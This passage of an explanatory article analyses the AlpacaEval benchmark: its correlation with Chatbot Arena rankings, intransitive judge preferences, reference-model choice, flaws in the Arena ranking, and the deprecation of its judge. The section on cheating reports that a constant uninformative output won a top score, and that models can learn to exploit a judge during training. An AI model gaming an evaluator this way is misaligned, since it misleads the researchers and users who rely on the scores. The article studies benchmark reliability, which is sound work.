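| Number of judgments | About 20,000 | About 2 million in the records studied |

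In the AlpacaFarm test, people and the simulated annotators compared answers to the same instructions. Arena voters see different questions and answers, so researchers can compare only the final rankings. A high correlation between the rankings is therefore better evidence that AlpacaEval's results carry over to ordinary use than agreement in the AlpacaFarm test, but a low correlation is harder to explain because the judge, the instructions or the votes could be responsible.

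Dubois and colleagues treat the Arena as a "silver standard". It was the largest public source of human judgments on chat models, but they suspect that voters focus more on surface features than on hard-to-check qualities such as accuracy. The crowdworkers had the same weakness. Live voting is also too expensive for testing models during development.

### The 2024 result

For the 38 models on both leaderboards, the raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate had a correlation of 0.94 with the Arena ranking (0.93 on the PyPI page). The length-balanced and length-normalized alternatives had correlations of 0.95 and 0.96, and the length-controlled win rate had a correlation of 0.98. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 means a typical model is about four places from its Arena rank, and 0.98 means about two.

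Dubois and colleagues checked the improvement with a bootstrap test, which redraws the data at random many times to estimate how much a result depends on chance. The p-value was 0.07 for the comparison with the raw win rate, meaning that if length control made no real difference, a gain this large would still turn up about 7% of the time. The p-value was 0.06 for the comparison with MT-Bench, which shared 34 models with the Arena.

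Neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Together they are fair evidence that length control brought the ranking closer to the votes, but they don't rule out chance. The paper's conclusion that the correlation increased "significantly" is too strong if the word is meant statistically. The researchers also chose this correction over others partly because it matched the Arena best on these same models, so 0.98 may be slightly too high.

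### Circular preferences

AlpacaEval compares each model only with a single reference model. This works well if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested for transitivity with 20 models on AlpacaEval's instructions.

They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, with AlpacaEval's own prompt. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. They then looked at four trios of models and counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent:

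| Trio | Gaps in ability | Inconsistent, counting near-ties | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen1.5 72B, Mistral 7B | Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (March 2023) | Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% |

The first percentage treats any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. It includes cases where A beats B and B beats C, but A only ties with C. The second percentage ignores ties and counts only cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

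Full circles, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, were rare. They were most common when the three models were close in ability. A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce them 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular.

Most of these circles also depended on the order of the answers. In the last trio, 23 of the 805 instructions produced a circle, and on 22 of those, swapping the answers changed at least one of the judge's choices. Asking the judge to reason before choosing made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of circles from 23 to 47.

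GPT-3.5 Turbo gave inconsistent preferences on 21 to 23% of instructions when near-ties counted, but it gave fully circular ones (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) on at most 2%. Xu and colleagues averaged out its strong preference for one position and suggest that other fixed biases remained, such as a bias toward long answers. Fixed biases produce perfectly transitive preferences, so a lack of circles is no better evidence of good judgment than a low variance score.

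The inconsistencies mostly canceled out over the 805 instructions. No three of the 20 models beat one another in a circle when judged by overall win rates. One such circle appeared when the researchers used a single call with the answers in random order, which is closer to how AlpacaEval works. In that test, Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

### How the reference model affects the ranking

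Even without circular preferences, the choice of reference model changed the order. Xu and colleagues ranked the models 20 times, using each one as the reference in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking, and on average, two rankings agreed on 61% of places.

They attribute this to the judge's inconsistent preferences, but there are other causes. Sampling error alone would make models with similar win rates swap places. A perfectly consistent judge can also produce different rankings, because a win rate counts how often a model beats the reference and ignores by how much. In this invented example, models A and B answer equal numbers of coding and writing instructions, and the judge always prefers the answer of higher quality:

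| Model | Quality on coding | Quality on writing | Win rate against a reference of quality 7 | Win rate against a reference of quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0% | 100% |

Model A ranks first with the stronger reference and second with the weaker one, although the judge has made no inconsistent choices.

One solution is to compare every model with every other and calculate Bradley–Terry ratings from the results. This raised the Spearman correlation with the Arena from 95.0% to 96.4% with length control, and from 81.4% to 85.4% without it.

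The length-controlled gain is small. In a list of 20 models, it is about the same as moving one model from five places away from its Arena rank to three. Achieving it also requires 190 pairings for 20 models instead of 19. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a tournament that matches a new model with opponents close to its level. Adding a model to a list of 20 would take about five pairings, and the resulting rankings were almost as good as those from the full set of pairings.

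Choosing a better reference is a cheaper option. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on AlpacaEval's instructions, with the open model DeepSeek-V3 as judge, and compared the ranking from each reference with the ranking from all pairings. With Mixtral 8x22B as the reference, only one of the 55 pairs of models was in the wrong order. Six pairs were wrong with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the one AlpacaEval uses, and 11 were wrong with the much weaker Falcon 40B. These counts measure errors against the judge's own full ranking, so they don't include any disagreement between the judge and people.

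The best references were usually models of middling ability, which supports AlpacaFarm's reason for choosing Davinci003. In the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts in the Arena-Hard 2.0 benchmark, so those prompts did little to separate the other models when o3 was the reference. A very weak reference also separates models poorly, because it loses to all of them on many prompts.

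Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that the reference model has to change as models improve. AlpacaEval has used GPT-4 Turbo as its reference since January 2024. That model was near the top of the leaderboard then, but it is far behind the best models of 2026, which would presumably beat it on most instructions. It is still a reasonable reference for the small open models that many researchers train.

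The benchmark's size also limits how finely it can rank models. Suppose two models get different results against the reference on some instructions, and the stronger model does better on 55% of those. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, detecting this difference reliably takes 617 such instructions. Even with their most informative reference, getting that many would take about 1,010 instructions in total, more than AlpacaEval's 805. Their calculation assumes that each verdict is a win, a loss or a tie. AlpacaEval 2.0's probabilities contain more information, so it may need somewhat fewer instructions.

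### Other Arena rankings, other models

Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 81.4% for AlpacaEval's raw win rate, much lower than the 94% that Dubois and colleagues had found a few months earlier. Dubois and colleagues used the Arena's plain ranking, while Xu and colleagues used a style-controlled version from September 15, 2024, which is meant to remove the influence of an answer's style, including its length, from the votes. AlpacaEval's raw win rate still favored longer answers, so it matched this ranking less well. The correlation for the length-controlled win rate, which makes a similar correction, remained high at 95.0%.

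The list of models had also shrunk from 38 to 20. A correlation depends on how widely the models differ, as it did for the AlpacaFarm models, so correlations from different lists aren't directly comparable, even with the same Arena version.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, repeated the comparison with 23 models, including newer ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. These are the Spearman correlations from all three studies:

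| Study | Models | Arena ranking | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | Plain, 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 | Style-controlled, September 2024 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 | Style-controlled, April 2025 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 | Plain, 2025 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Both kinds of win rate matched the Arena rankings less closely on the newer list, and length control no longer improved the match, even with the style-controlled ranking. Some of the errors were large. Gemma 2 9B had a length-controlled win rate of 44.9%, while Llama 3.1 405B, a model 45 times its size, had 39.2%. Arena voters ranked the Llama model 22nd and the Gemma model 74th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth of the 23 models in the Arena but tenth by length-controlled win rate.

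Liu and colleagues think correlations fell because stronger models are harder to rank. Their published scores support this, giving a length-controlled correlation of about 0.34 among the 12 models that ranked highest in the Arena and 0.71 among the other 11. Both figures are imprecise because they cover so few models, but they fit the earlier finding by Gao, Liu and colleagues that benchmarks of this kind do much worse on pairs of models with similar Arena ratings.

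Harder comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because other benchmarks did better on the same 23 models. Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult and technical prompts, reached 0.91 against the style-controlled ranking. IFEval, which uses simple programs instead of a judge to check whether answers follow instructions about things like format, reached 0.92. AlpacaEval's instructions may have become too easy to distinguish strong models, a limitation its developers had warned about. Model developers had also had another year to adapt their models to the benchmark.

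Harder prompts haven't fully solved the problem either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the rankings of 22 models on Arena-Hard 2.0 with the Arena ranking of September 2025, using Kendall correlation. This measure is based on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings, and it usually gives lower numbers than Spearman. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average over all references was 0.48, meaning about 74% of pairs were in the same order. Xu and colleagues' length-controlled result for AlpacaEval was 0.82 on this measure, or 91% of pairs. Comparing every model with every other raised the Arena-Hard figure only to 0.50, so a poor choice of reference was not the main reason for the weak match.

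*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026) ranked nine versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in their settings for direct preference optimization. Three other chat evaluations agreed closely on the order, with an average correlation of 0.92. AlpacaEval 2.0 correlated negatively with all three, from −0.17 to −0.42. At the study's other two model sizes, its correlations with the same evaluations were between 0.60 and 0.95.

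AlpacaEval may still have been right about the 8-billion-parameter versions. Only nine versions were compared, and no human votes were available to show which evaluations were right. At least two of the other evaluations, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, also use a language model as judge. But someone choosing training settings by AlpacaEval alone would have picked very different ones.

### Faults in the Arena ranking

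A low correlation with the Arena can also result from problems in the Arena's rankings. Singh and colleagues found several practices that made those rankings less reliable between January 2024 and April 2025.

The most serious problem with the Arena's ratings was private testing, in which a few companies could test many versions of a model in secret and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores raises a rating even when the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each had a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

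Companies also received very unequal amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The data are valuable for training. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore climb the ranking by learning what Arena visitors ask and like, without improving much at anything else.

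Finally, the organizers had retired 205 of the 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Bradley–Terry ratings depend on models being connected through common opponents and on conditions staying similar over time. Retiring models while visitors' questions change can distort the ratings of the remaining models. Open models, which make up much of AlpacaEval's leaderboard, were more likely to be retired.

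Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they say their experience submitting models prompted the study. This gives them a stake in the result, but they disclose it, and much of the evidence comes from public records.

These faults can raise or lower the correlations. Errors in the Arena ranking lower the correlation of any benchmark. If the published ratings had a correlation of only 0.95 with what voters would prefer under fair conditions, a judge that matched those preferences exactly would also have a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings. Tastes that voters and the judge share raise the correlation, just as shared tastes raised agreement with the crowdworkers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the Arena's possible biases and use it because they know of no better alternative. That is defensible for a benchmark meant to predict human preferences, but differences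 of a few hundredths between correlations shouldn't carry much weight.

### Correlation and cheating

AlpacaEval 2.0 had a correlation of 0.98 with human votes. However, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that an entry giving the same uninformative output to every prompt could still get a top score, with a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of entry. The 38 models behind the correlation were built to answer questions, and both the judge and the voters generally liked the better models' answers. The correlation describes how well the score follows quality among models like these. It is not evidence about the outputs that someone trying to cheat will look for, which an ordinary model would never produce.

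A single cheating entry might be hard to detect from the correlation. If AlpacaEval's list had included a 39th entry that the judge ranked first and people ranked last, the correlation would have fallen from 0.98 to about 0.83, which is still higher than several correlations that later studies found without any cheating.

Researchers need to test resistance to gaming separately, by deliberately trying to raise the score without improving the answers. Dubois and colleagues did this for length, by prompting models for more detail and by truncating answers. Passing those tests showed some resistance to those tricks, but not to others. Possible vulnerability to other tricks is a serious weakness on a public leaderboard, where a high rank has commercial value. It matters less to researchers who test their own models in private, although a model can still learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses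 during training without anyone intending it.

### Who still uses AlpacaEval, and can they run it?

AlpacaEval remains common in research on training methods. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) evaluates its models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, and describes AlpacaEval 2.0 as one of the most widely used and trusted benchmarks for instruction tuning. Papers from July and October 2026 also report AlpacaEval results. Such research typically compares several ways of training the same small open model. GPT-4 Turbo is still a suitable baseline for these models, but they often differ by amounts that AlpacaEval measures least reliably.

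AlpacaEval 2.0 has become difficult to run in its original form because it uses a specific GPT-4 Turbo model, gpt-4-1106-preview, both as the judge and to generate the reference answers. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user noted that OpenAI had scheduled the model's shutdown for October 23, 2026, but that it had stopped working on March 26. Both dates have passed. According to OpenAI's documentation, models that have been shut down no longer accept requests through the standard API, which AlpacaEval uses.

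Losing the judge matters more than losing the reference model. The package includes GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers to all 805 instructions, so new models can still be compared with it. The old judgments are also still available, so anyone can recalculate the published win rates. But the original judge can no longer evaluate a new model's answers.

Researchers can substitute another judge, but its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones on the leaderboard. Win rates can change even when the ranking doesn't, as in Dubois and colleagues' test of three judges. The length correction would also need refitting, because its estimates of each instruction's difficulty came from the original judge's choices. A fair comparison requires running the new judge on the answers of every model of interest, including older models, whose answers are mostly available.

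AlpacaEval 2.0 results published since the shutdown must come either from judgments made before it or from a different judge. Readers need to know which, because the benchmark's name no longer identifies the judge. An open-weight judge would avoid a repeat, because no company could withdraw it. Llama 3 70B agreed with the crowdworkers almost as often as AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge did, but its agreement with Arena votes would need to be tested separately.
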